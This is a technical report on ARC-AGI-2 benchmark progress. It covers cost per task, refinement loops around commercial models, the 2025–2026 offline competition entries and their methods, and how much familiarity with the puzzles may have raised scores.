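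DeepSeek V4 Flash is therefore cheap mainly because its tokens are cheap. This is partly because the model uses only 13 billion of its parameters at a time, so each token requires relatively little computing. But the price also includes whatever profit or loss the company accepts, and outsiders can't tell how much of the price difference comes from pricing strategy.

A company can also change the price of an existing model. The Foundation recorded $2.52 per task for o3 at medium effort in April 2025, but $0.83 at high effort in its later comparison. High effort normally uses more tokens, so OpenAI had almost certainly cut its price per token in between. A chart that mixed the two results would make it look as if more reasoning lowered the cost.

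Technical faults can raise the cost too. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system that calls GPT-5.2 many times for each puzzle. The system cost $19.69 per task on the public tasks and $38.99 on the Semi-Private set, although the Foundation had matched the two sets for difficulty. The paper attributes the difference to failed requests. On the public tasks, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests succeeded. The paper doesn't report the failure rate for the Semi-Private run, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

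Even a real fall in cost may come from sampling fewer answers per task rather than from producing each answer more cheaply. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* calculates that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 also fell about 390-fold, from $4,500 per task for the o3 preview to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. The match with the ARC-AGI-2 figure is a coincidence. The survey attributes most of the fall to less parallel sampling, and the arithmetic supports this. The preview sampled 1,024 answers per task, so each answer cost about $4.40, which is less than the cost of a whole task with GPT-5.2 Pro.

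The largest omission from the cost per task is the cost of training. A company might spend millions of dollars teaching a model to reason about grids, and that spending would affect the cost per task only indirectly, through the price of tokens.

### Did ARC-AGI-2 resist scaling?

The Foundation's launch forecasts for the o3 preview implied a gain of only about two points for each doubling of computing. The result for o3-pro showed that such a low forecast was justified for models of the time. But the gain per doubling depends on the model. GPT-5.5 gained 29 points from a single doubling in the steepest part of its curve, and it reached 85% without costing thousands of dollars per puzzle.

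The survey's argument that high scores depended on heavy spending was also soon out of date. It cited costs of $7 to $14 per task for scores around 85%, and a month later GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task.

GPT-5.5 also scored 82 points higher than o3 at medium effort while costing less, so larger budgets per puzzle can't explain the improvement between them. But GPT-5.5 still needed extra computing to reach its high scores, because it solved only a third of the puzzles at low effort. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued, in Epoch AI's summary, that reinforcement learning helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers have to pay for more tokens to get the benefit. This would explain why extra effort raised GPT-5.5's score a lot but o4-mini's only a little.

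Ord also argued that reinforcement learning gives poor returns by itself. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, showed scores on a mathematics contest rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much computing per answer. Scores rose only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much training. Ord concluded that it would take 10,000 times as much training to match the effect of 100 times as much computing per answer. Epoch AI considers this estimate shaky because the charts had few data points and no numbers on the computing axis, and because training methods have probably improved since then.

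The effects of better training and larger models are harder to separate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't normally publish model sizes, and a new release may change the size, training data and training method at once. Open-weight models provide better evidence. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 has the same architecture, size and price as the earlier V4 Flash but scored about 50 on the firm's general index, up from 40. Further training is the most likely cause of that gain. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek's larger Pro model did no better than Flash.

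These two comparisons suggest that training mattered more than size, but together they are not a proper experiment. The gain from training was measured on a different test because the Foundation's list has no ARC-AGI-2 score for the earlier Flash. The Pro model may also have been trained differently from Flash, and weaker training could have hidden any advantage from its size. According to the survey, a larger model may also score higher because it has absorbed more ARC-like data, even if it reasons no better.

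### Does efficiency still need new ideas?

In December 2025, ARC Prize called accuracy mainly an engineering problem but said the efficiency gap "remains bottlenecked by science and ideas." That was a reasonable reading of prices at the time. The best verified single model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, while reaching 54% took extra software around the model and cost about $30 per task.

The efficiency gap, measured by price, then narrowed quickly but didn't close. GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% in April 2026 at $1.87 per task, still several times the offline competition's computing budget per task. In July, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost far less than that budget but scored only 61.4%.

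Whether these lower prices refute the Foundation's view depends on what counts as a new idea. DeepSeek improved V4 Flash without changing its architecture, which looks more like engineering than new science. OpenAI might have made a discovery while developing GPT-5.5, but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to know. The Foundation had also said that costs would fall as engineering progressed, so cheaper models alone don't contradict its view.

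The Foundation's position is stronger if efficiency means how much work a solver does. DeepSeek V4 Flash used an estimated 145,000 tokens per puzzle, about as much text as a long novel, whereas the volunteers took an average of 2.7 minutes. Chollet's original definition was stricter because it also counted prior knowledge and practice, which DeepSeek's four-cent cost doesn't include.

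## What do refinement loops add to a model?

A refinement loop is software that tests a model's proposed solutions and prompts it for better ones, rather than making the model reason for longer. In late 2025, one such loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's verified score from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31.

### How the loop works

The details vary between systems, but the basic procedure is this:

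1. The software sends a model the example pairs and the test input, and the model writes a rule for turning inputs into outputs. The rule can be a Python program or instructions in plain English.
2. The software applies the rule to each example input and compares the result with the known output, cell by cell.
3. If any example comes out wrong, the software shows the model its rule with the wrong cells marked, and the model writes a revised rule.
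4. The software keeps the best-scoring rules and repeats steps 2 and 3 until a rule fits every example or the budget runs out.
5. The best rules produce the answers for the test input. Since the benchmark allows two attempts, a system can submit two different outputs.

Suppose a puzzle has two examples, each a black 5 by 5 grid with blue horizontal bars. In the first, a four-cell bar is above a two-cell bar, and the upper bar turns red. In the second, the bars are two, four and three cells long from top to bottom, and the middle one turns red.

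In round one, the model writes a program that turns the top bar red. This works on the first example. On the second, it wrongly recolours the two-cell bar and leaves the four-cell bar blue, so six of the 25 cells are wrong and the program scores 76% on that example. The software sends the program back to the model with those cells marked. In round two, the model writes a program that turns the longest bar red. It reproduces both outputs, so the loop stops.

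The puzzle supplies the correct outputs for its examples, so the software can find a mistake by comparing its own outputs with them. This requires no judgment and no access to the test answer.

A rule can still pass this check and fail the test. Suppose the second program measures a bar by counting its cells from left to right, and the test input has a vertical bar of five cells and a horizontal bar of three. The program treats the vertical bar as one cell long, so it colours the horizontal one instead. Neither example has a vertical bar, so the check couldn't reveal the error.

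Real tasks have the same problem. Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), an AI company's account of its own loop, describes task 1ae2feb7, in which every example has a red dividing line with a pattern to its left. One test input has a yellow line that stops short of the grid's full height, and another has a green line with the pattern on its right. A program that looks for a red line fits all the examples but fails on both of these test inputs.

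Developers therefore need a way to choose among rules that fit the examples. Imbue bases 90% of a program's score on the examples, 7% on a model's rating of how well the program suits the test inputs, and 3% on simplicity, with penalties for long code and fixed colours. Poetiq uses a vote instead. In the version of its code that Hale (2025) uploaded, several solvers run in parallel, and the software groups programs that give the same test output. Among programs that fit the examples, it ranks the output with the most votes first.

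### Berman, Pang and Poetiq

*How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes Jeremy Berman's first system, which had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python functions for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Berman switched from Python to English for ARC-AGI-2 because its rules often depend on context and would have needed long, brittle code.

Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes the newer system, which starts by having Grok 4 write 30 sets of instructions. If none fits every example, Grok 4 revises the best five separately. If that fails too, it reads the five best together and writes five new sets that combine their strengths, for a maximum of 40 sets. More context didn't always help at this last stage, because the model could lose focus or reach its context limit.

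A computer can't run English instructions directly, so further calls to Grok 4 apply them to the example inputs. A correct rule can therefore fail because the model applies it badly. Trelis says in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that the approach was not possible with models weaker than Grok 4.

Eric Pang kept using Python and tried to have the system reuse work from earlier puzzles. Part of a program that handles falling objects in one task may be useful in another. *Efficient Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pang, 2025) describes a library that starts empty and gains the best new program from each puzzle. On a new puzzle, the software tests the saved programs on the examples and gives Grok 4 two that do fairly well. After one pass through the 1,000 training tasks, the library held 538 programs. Grok 4 then wrote only ten new programs for each hidden task.

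ARC Prize lists a total cost of $3,648 for Berman's run and $476 for Pang's, or $30.40 and $3.97 per task. Berman's system cost nearly eight times as much and solved about four more tasks, too small a difference to show that English works better. Imbue tried English-only rules, which cost much more to run, and found no significant gain.

Poetiq's system also writes and revises Python. Its published settings allow up to eight solvers with up to ten rounds each, or about 80 programs at most. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) gives the system's verified score as 54% at $30.57 per task, compared with 45% at $77.16 for the Gemini 3 Deep Think preview. Poetiq also reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 per task, so the method doesn't depend on Google's model. But the system solved only about 28 more tasks than Gemini 3 Pro alone, at roughly $130 in extra computing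 for each additional task.

### Does the feedback help, or just the extra attempts?

The highest verified score for an outside system in early 2026 came from a design that mostly avoids revision. The system, built by independent researcher Johan Land, scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. It generates up to 29 candidate answers independently, some by reasoning in text, some from images and some by writing code. Three judges, each a call to a model, then read all the candidates' reasoning together and choose the final answers.

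Land designed it this way because the right answer to a very hard puzzle often appears in only a minority of the candidates, so a majority vote would discard it. On the public tasks, the judges got seven more test cases right than a majority vote would have. Land also found that iterative refinement made the candidates more alike and lowered the score.

| System | Model alone | With the system | Cost per task | Candidates per task |
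|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, September 2025 | 16.0% (Grok 4) | 26.0% | $3.97 | 10 |
| Berman, September 2025 | 16.0% (Grok 4) | 29.4% | $30.40 | Up to 40 |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | 31% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 54% | $30.57 | Up to about 80 |
| Land, early 2026 | 52.9% (GPT-5.2) | 72.9% | $38.99 | Up to 29 |

Pang had found the opposite in a small trial on 40 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, where showing the model its errors significantly improved results. Both findings could be right, because marked errors help a model repair a nearly correct rule but may also keep it working on an idea it should abandon. Imbue tries to avoid this by randomly asking the model for either a small correction or a complete rethink.

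The scores in the table don't show how much feedback adds, because they compare many attempts with a single run of the model. A fairer test would give the model the same number of independent attempts, choose among them using the examples, and compare the result with the refinement loop's score. Land's result suggests that extra attempts and careful selection could account for a large part of the gain.

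### Is this brute force?

The programs of 2020 also generated candidates, tested them mechanically and kept those that fit. The first successful systems built on language models still needed a very large number of tries. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* describes how Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write around 8,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. With that many attempts, some successes may have been luck. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog wanted a feedback loop instead, and expected it to need far fewer samples.

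The number of tries per puzzle fell to 500 for Berman's first system, 40 for the second and ten for Pang's. Forty tries would not be enough to test every one-step program in a language of 50 grid operations, so the model in a system that solves hard puzzles in so few tries must be producing good candidates. Pang acknowledged that the comparison with earlier systems was uneven because those systems had used older models.

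But the number of candidates understates the amount of searching, because a reasoning model may consider and reject many uncounted rules before it writes one down. Berman's candidates cost at least 76 cents each on average, including the checks, whereas a traditional search program can test a candidate for almost nothing.

The newer loops use the model's understanding of the puzzle to choose which rules to try, so their method isn't brute force. Imbue's results support this. It ran the same loop with the same prompts on three models, and the weakest, Kimi K2.5, reached only 34.0% on the public tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1% on them without a loop. The cost objection is harder to dismiss, since $130 per extra puzzle is a lot to pay.

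### What happened to the advantage?

Single models caught up with Poetiq before the end of December 2025. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* reports that the standard GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task. It solved about one task fewer than Poetiq's system and cost a sixteenth as much. Land's system also led only briefly before the new Gemini 3 Deep Think passed it in February at about a third of the cost.

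Developers can put a newer model inside the loop. The Decoder reports that Poetiq scored 75% on the public tasks using GPT-5.2, at under $8 per task. Imbue's self-reported results, also on the public tasks, show how the gain from a loop changes as the model improves.

| Model | Alone | With Imbue's loop | Cost per task with the loop | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | $2.67 | 25% |
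| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | $2.42 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | $8.71 | 59% |

The loop added only seven points to the strongest model's score, but that model had failed few tasks without it. The stronger the model, the larger the share of its failures the loop eliminated. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's verified score on the hidden tasks was 11 points lower than its public score, so 95.1% is probably too high an estimate of the loop's score on the hidden tasks.

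Claude Opus 5 scored 95% on the same public tasks in July 2026 without a loop. Imbue had reached that score about five months earlier by using a loop with an older model. A loop can therefore be worth paying for if someone needs better answers now, but on these puzzles it has usually been cheaper to wait for the next generation of models.

In its review of 2025, ARC Prize predicted that general refinement methods would move "behind the API", the interface through which customers' software uses a model. In other words, AI companies would build the loops into their own products. The rise in single-model scores fits this prediction, but better training could also explain it. A model can't write and run code during the Foundation's tests, so it would have to check a rule by working through the grids in its reasoning.

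Moving such loops into general products also requires a way to check the answers. ARC puzzles always come with solved examples, which requests for legal advice usually lack. An observer cited by The Decoder objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to these puzzles and might not transfer. ARC Prize accepted that each system it had seen was built for one kind of problem, but thought existing tools could make the method general wherever software can test an answer.

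The Foundation also expected software around the models to keep setting records on particular tasks. That is now hard to judge for ARC-AGI-2. Single models hold the top verified scores, but when Imbue submitted its system for testing on the hidden tasks, it learned that evaluations of new community entries were on hold. Confluence Lab reported 97.9% in February 2026, at $11.77 per task. That is higher than any verified score, but it also comes from the public tasks.

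## How did offline systems in the open competition go from 24% to 91%?

The best offline program solved about 29 of the 120 Private tasks in 2025 and about 110 in 2026, on the same hardware and with the same twelve-hour limit. Competitors had much stronger open-weight models in 2026. But two teams that used the same open model finished 30 points apart, so a lot also depended on what each team built around the model.

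### The rules and the prizes

Competition entries can run for at most twelve hours on four L4 processors with no internet connection, so teams cannot use commercial models and have to use models they can download.

ARC Prize also requires prizewinners to release their own code under a licence with almost no conditions. They can build on other people's work only if its licence allows public sharing. Teams have to publish their code before the final scores come out, so they can't wait to see them before deciding whether to share it. Several 2026 entries started from the 2025 winner's released code.

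In 2025, ARC Prize offered a $700,000 Grand Prize to be split among up to five teams that scored above 85%. No team came close, and the top five teams shared $50,000.

ARC Prize decided that 2026 would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2 in an official competition, so holding the prize money over to another year no longer made sense. In its March 2026 rules, it promised $425,000 to the top scorer, whatever the score. It later kept the $700,000 total but divided it differently.

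| 2026 prize | Amount | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Prizes | $275,000 | The eight best entries, with $75,000 for first place |
| Grand Prize | $275,000 | The best written account of a solution |
| Bonus Prize | $150,000 | Scoring at least 85% on the Private set |

ARC Prize also offered up to $450,000 for research papers, covering both the grid puzzles and the interactive games. According to its *Paper Prize* page, each paper needed a competition entry that demonstrated its approach, but the entry didn't need a high score.

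### How did NVARC win in 2025?

NVARC was a team of two NVIDIA researchers, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget. NVIDIA described their 24.03% as a public leaderboard score, but ARC Prize lists it as their score on the Private set. It was higher than GPT-5 Pro's 18.3%, the best verified score for a single commercial model in October 2025, although GPT-5 Pro was tested on the Semi-Private set.

The main part of the system was a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team reduced its vocabulary to 16 tokens, mostly the ten colours and a few markers, so that it could only produce grids and didn't reason in words or write programs.

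Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, describe the pipeline in detail because they built one of their own entries on it. NVARC first trained the model on 3.26 million samples from about 105,000 puzzles. Around 90% of the puzzles were synthetic, with descriptions and code written by a language model. During the competition run, the released version then handles each puzzle like this:

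1. The software makes 128 altered copies of the example pairs by rotating or mirroring the grids and swapping the colours. It trains the model briefly on these copies, which is the test-time training that the 2024 leaders had also used.
2. It shows the model the test input in 16 altered versions.
3. For each version, it builds the output cell by cell and follows every continuation whose total probability stays above 0.2. Since probabilities add up to 1, only a handful of complete grids can survive.
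4. It converts the surviving grids back to the original colours and orientation, then has the model rate how likely each one is in eight new versions of the puzzle.
5. It submits the two grids with the best combination of frequency and rated likelihood.

In the invented puzzle from earlier, a coloured cell in the top row becomes a full column. If the software turns the grids sideways and swaps yellow for green, the cell becomes a full green row, but the rule is the same. A model that has found the rule should give the same answer in every version, while a mistake is more likely to show up in only a few.

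This takes a lot of computing. Nguyen and Trinh measured between 517 and 1,371 seconds per puzzle on one L4 processor, while the competition allows an average of 720. The released model averaged 28.96% over four runs on the Semi-Private set, compared with 10.42% when they dropped both the test-time training and the search and had a larger model choose among plain answers.

NVARC's final entry was an ensemble, combining answers from more than one model. Its second component was based on the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network described below.

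Other teams also relied on large numbers of generated puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with only about 200 million parameters, trained on more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks. Its task generator used symmetries, paths through the grid and cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours.

### The ARChitects' masked-diffusion model

The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%. Their 2024 system had written each grid in reading order, as NVARC's did, so it had to fill in the top-left corner before the rest. In a puzzle about completing a symmetrical picture, the evidence for that corner might be at the bottom right.

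The ARChitects' new system used masked diffusion. The model starts with every output cell hidden and predicts all of them together, so any cell can depend on any other. They fed the model's guesses back into it to improve them over several passes. They started from LLaDA-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, already trained to fill in hidden words.

The ARChitects also changed how the model keeps track of position. A language model normally numbers its tokens in a single sequence, so in a grid 30 cells wide, with a marker at the end of each row, a cell and the one directly below it are 31 tokens apart. The ARChitects gave each cell a row and a column instead, which makes vertical neighbours as close as horizontal ones.

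The method requires the model to know the output's height and width before it starts. This is easy when the output is the same size as the input, as it is for about 70% of the pairs in the Public Evaluation set. For the rest, another part of the system has to work out the size first, and if it gets the size wrong, the answer will be wrong too.

Scores fell sharply after second place. MindsAI, which had the highest score in 2024, came third with 12.6%. The teams in fourth and fifth place scored 6.7% and 6.5%, or about eight tasks each.

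### Two tiny networks

Some of the most discussed work of 2025 scored much lower but used far smaller models. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, scored about 8% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks with 7 million parameters, less than 1/500 as many as NVARC's model. It won the $50,000 first prize for papers.

The network stores its current answer and a set of numbers that it uses as a scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, based on the puzzle, the answer and the scratchpad's current contents. Then it uses the scratchpad to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle. Reusing the same few layers lets a small network carry out a long calculation. The network is trained only on grid puzzles, not on language or code.

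CompressARC, by Isaac Liao, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and it doesn't train on other puzzles. For each puzzle, it starts with a random network and trains it to reproduce that puzzle's known grids using as little information as possible. If each output contains one full column of colour, for example, recording the column and its colour takes less information than listing every cell, so training pushes the network towards that kind of shorter description. The same network then fills in the missing output.

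CompressARC scored 4%, or about five tasks, which is below the benchmark's 5% noise threshold. But it solved at least a fifth of the easier ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which is too many to be luck.

Follow-up work on small networks made slow progress at first. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, half a point above the original, which is a gain of less than one task. It also cites a network called URM that reached 16.0% with a single attempt per test input, but URM had twice as many blocks of layers and trained for twice as long. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

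### The 2026 results

ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on the Private set. Tufa Labs finished second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, where Chen was the runner-up. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

Chen's score is equivalent to 109.5 tasks, seven and a half more than the threshold. A system that solves exactly 85% of such puzzles in the long run would do this well only about 3% of the time. The score also puts the best offline program only about four months behind commercial models. GPT-5.6 was the first commercial model to score above 91.25%, in July 2026, and competition entries closed on 2 November. That comparison is approximate because the scores come from different hidden sets.

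Reports of the prizes are a little confused. Faisal writes that passing 85% unlocked the Grand Prize, but that was the 2025 rule. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first Grand Prize, which may well be right, but under the 2026 rules it would have been for the write-up. Faisal puts Chen's total winnings at roughly $450,000. First place, the Grand Prize and a quarter of the Bonus Prize would come to $387,500, and second place on ARC-AGI-3 or a paper award could account for the rest. The rules had offered the Bonus Prize to the first solution above 85%, but ARC Prize had reserved the right to issue more awards than planned, and the four teams shared the prize.

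ARC Prize also grew, from 15,154 entries by 1,455 teams in 2025 to 98,208 entries by 8,466 teams across its two Kaggle competitions in 2026. More teams trying more ideas would have raised the top score somewhat even with the same models.

### How can a 176-billion-parameter model run on four small processors?

Faisal and EconoTimes report Chen's score without explaining the method. Frieder explains how a system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which again used the Semi-Private set in 2026. A system can score a few points lower on the Private set, as NVARC did in 2025, when it scored 27.64% on the public leaderboard.

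Frieder's system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model about 44 times the size of NVARC's. Measurements by Nguyen and Trinh, who used the same model in a separate entry, show why it was so difficult to run. Of its 176 billion parameters, 51 billion form a lookup table that can stay in the computer's ordinary memory. The other 125 billion would take up about 250 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but four L4 processors have only 96 gigabytes between them.

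The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 512 small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only ten of them. This makes the model fast for its size, because only 6 billion parameters are active at a time, but every expert has to be in memory in case the router selects it.

Frieder combined several ways to shrink the model. Expert pruning removes some of the experts. Quantization stores each number in the remaining experts with three bits instead of 16. Even without pruning, quantization would shrink the full set of experts to about 45 gigabytes. Both methods can damage the model, so the system also uses distillation, which trains the compressed model to imitate the original.

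Memory has to hold the model and, for each puzzle in progress, the text the model has read and written so far. In Nguyen and Trinh's first setup, the experts were stored at four bits per number, which left enough memory for only four requests at once. When they simulated a later setup that still had every expert, 160 of about 343 test inputs got no answer before time ran out. After they pruned each layer to 296 experts and made other changes, the model could handle 56 requests at once.

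Choosing which experts to remove took some care. Nguyen and Trinh tested the pruned models on 246 attempts at public puzzles.

| Experts kept per layer | How they chose the experts | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | No pruning | 78 |
| 384 | Strength of each expert's output on coding work | 87 |
| 288 | The same measure, with a deeper cut | 66 |
| 288 | How often ARC puzzles used each expert | 58 |

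Removing a quarter of the experts did no measurable harm, and the nine extra correct attempts could be due to chance. Keeping the experts used most on ARC puzzles gave the worst result. Another list with 288 experts did well on grids but left out experts needed for writing code, and more than a third of the programs the model wrote with it wouldn't run. Adding back eight experts per layer, chosen mostly for their use in code, reduced that share from 38% to 5% in a matched test.

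Frieder also changed the software that runs the model. It keeps each agent's session in memory while the agent waits for a program to finish, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the session afterwards. Nguyen and Trinh measured how much such reprocessing can matter with another model, Qwen3.8-27B. Requesting a program separately after each answer took about 1.8 of the twelve hours and lowered the score from 26.81% to 21.39%. Frieder's system also saves time by using a small model to predict the next tokens, which the large model then checks.

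### What do the agents do?

In Frieder's system, several agents work on a puzzle independently. Each is a copy of the model with its own workspace, where it writes and tests programs to transform the grids. A refiner then inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers. The agents run on Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, but use the open model instead of OpenAI's own.

This is a version of the refinement loop that commercial systems had used in 2025, running offline on a fixed budget. The separate workspaces probably help keep the agents from all settling on the same wrong idea. A program that fits every example can still be wrong, so the refiner is useful even then. In one of Nguyen and Trinh's tests with Qwen3.8-27B, 98 programs fit every example, but only 76 gave the right answer to the test input.

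Frieder recorded the agents' sessions and used them for further training, including reinforcement learning. One of the entries selected for the final ranking used weights trained this way. Frieder doesn't credit any single component with the result, hence the phrase "no silver bullets" in the title.

### Better open models or better methods?

Nguyen and Trinh's paper is the best available evidence on this because they entered three models under the same limits and made 189 runs on the Semi-Private set. The table adds Frieder's result for comparison.

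| Model | Team | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC's model, 4 billion parameters | Nguyen and Trinh | 28.96% | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 27 billion | Nguyen and Trinh | 26.81% | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 176 billion | Nguyen and Trinh | 25.00% | 56.67% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 176 billion | Frieder | — | 87.22% |

Both scores for NVARC's model are averages of several runs, while each of the other scores comes from a single run. Scores from repeated runs of the same NVARC setup typically differed from their average by about two points, so the larger gaps in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

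The newer models were no better than NVARC's at first because of the competition's time limit. The Foundation had measured Qwen3.8-27B at 42.4% with no time limit, at $0.45 per task, about twice the competition's budget. Under the twelve-hour limit, the model often ran out of time in the middle of its reasoning. In an offline test, Nguyen and Trinh cut off 168 attempts at 64,000 tokens and made the model answer immediately, and only 14 of those answers were right.

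Most of the rise to 44.03% came from using the twelve hours better, for example by giving every puzzle one long attempt before starting second attempts, and by having the model write a program in the same request as its answer. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct reasoning did not measurably change its accuracy when both versions had the same number of tokens. A later training set that included reasoning from other companies' models seems to have lowered the score to 29.03%.

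A better base model was still necessary. Trelis spent about three months in 2025 on a system that used the open models of the time to write Python programs, and it scored 1.67%, or two tasks. The method of writing and checking programs was already known, but those models weren't good enough at it. Nguyen and Trinh, who used NVARC's older model, also had little room to improve. Further training on real ARC tasks and better scheduling added four points, but none of their models trained with new synthetic puzzles did better than the one trained only on real tasks.

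But the new base model doesn't explain the 30-point gap between the last two rows. Nguyen and Trinh did not fine-tune Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and their agent could test a program at most twice. Frieder's agents had full workspaces, a refiner reviewed their results, and the team trained the model on its own sessions. Any of these additions could account for much of the gap, but finding out which would require removing them one at a time.

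Fitting the model into the time limit also explains only part of the gap. Nguyen and Trinh ran the complete, unpruned model on the public tasks with no time limit and two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens, and it scored 49.31%. Frieder's compressed version scored 38 points higher on the hidden tasks, so the agents and the extra training must have done more than recover the performance lost to hardware limits.

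The contributions can't simply be added up, because the agent methods depend on a model that can write working code. A reasonable summary is that the new open models made a high score possible, and the competitors' methods accounted for most of the gain from roughly 50% to 87%.

### Can a system do well without a large language model?

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far a system could get without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, searches for a short program that reproduces the examples with few errors. It uses an evolutionary search much like the 2020 runner-up's genetic algorithm. Handwritten pattern-matchers, based on the kind of core knowledge that Chollet listed, guide the search.

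AlexNot solved 16 tasks in the Public Evaluation set, a score of 13.33%. It used 30 seconds of CPU time per task, at a cost of $0.000035. Icecuber, the 2020 winner, scored 1.6% on the Semi-Private set. The comparison favours AlexNot, because its developers could see the public tasks during development. Even so, 16 tasks is a lot for a benchmark designed to resist program search.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system. AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes, which leaves NVARC's model nearly all of its twelve hours. The combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That is about three tasks more than NVARC's released model averaged in Nguyen and Trinh's four runs, and higher than any of those runs. The improvement is probably real but much smaller than 13 points. NVARC's model may already have solved most of the tasks AlexNot could solve,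 or AlexNot may have done worse on tasks its developers hadn't seen.

This result qualifies the claim that ARC-AGI-2 resists mechanical search. A well-guided search can solve some of the puzzles at almost no cost, but its score is far below 85%. Case and Danger present the combined system as evidence that the two approaches work better together, and they don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

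Faisal reports that a neural network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It is about a fiftieth the size of NVARC's model but solved roughly eight more tasks than that model did on average. It has about eleven times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model and scored more than four times as high as that model had on the public tasks a year earlier.

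This is fairly strong evidence that better methods alone could beat the 2025 winner, because a network trained from scratch doesn't benefit directly from the newer language models' training. It could have benefited indirectly if a language model wrote some of its training puzzles, but Faisal doesn't describe the data. The network also solved only about 43 tasks, 62 fewer than Frieder's agents did with a large pretrained model.

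## How much of the rise comes from familiarity with the puzzles?

Nobody can say exactly how much familiarity with the puzzles has raised scores, though the ARC Prize Foundation thinks that practice on puzzles of this kind has helped the leading models. In one outside test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 lost about a third of its ARC-AGI-2 score when researchers replaced the digits in the grids with other symbols. That model scored far below today's best, though, and nobody seems to have published the same test for a model that scores above 90%.

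A model could be familiar with the puzzles in several ways, and each would affect the scores differently.

| What the model learned from | Public score | Semi-Private score | Private score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked Semi-Private tasks | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| The public tasks themselves | Rises most | Rises a little | Rises a little |
| A very large number of similar puzzles | Rises | Rises | Rises |
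| Other work, such as coding or mathematics | Rises | Rises | Rises |

Comparing a model's scores on the three puzzle sets can reveal a leak or show that the model has memorised public answers. It can't separate practice on similar puzzles from general skill, because both raise all three scores by about the same amount. Researchers have to change the puzzles to tell the two apart. Commercial models also have no Private scores, because the Foundation never sends that set to a company.

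### Gemini's colour names

The Foundation's main evidence is a line that Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote while working on a puzzle in late 2025: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize (2025) says that its prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours, and that the model receives only arrays of digits. ARC's software shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta when it draws the grids for people, but nothing about the digits suggests these colours. Someone who picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would get both right one time in 90.

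The colour code is the same for every ARC task and has been public for years, so a model could learn it without ever seeing a hidden puzzle. Knowing the code also doesn't help much with finding a rule, because a rule like "extend the cell to the bottom edge" works the same way in any colour. The line therefore shows that Gemini's training data included enough ARC material for the model to recognise the format from digits alone, but it doesn't show that the data included the answers.

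If a model produced the right output for a hidden task with the example pairs removed, that would be better evidence of a leak, because the rule cannot be worked out from the format alone.

### Knowledge overfitting

In its technical report on the 2025 competition, ARC Prize describes a problem it calls "knowledge overfitting". If the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones, a model that has trained on enough puzzles of that kind can do well on the hidden ones too. This is subtler than ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training examples. A hidden test set should reveal ordinary overfitting, because the model does badly on new examples.

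*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on its interactive benchmark, explains how a company could make a model familiar with this kind of puzzle. The company asks a model to invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. It then repeats the process, potentially for millions of puzzles.

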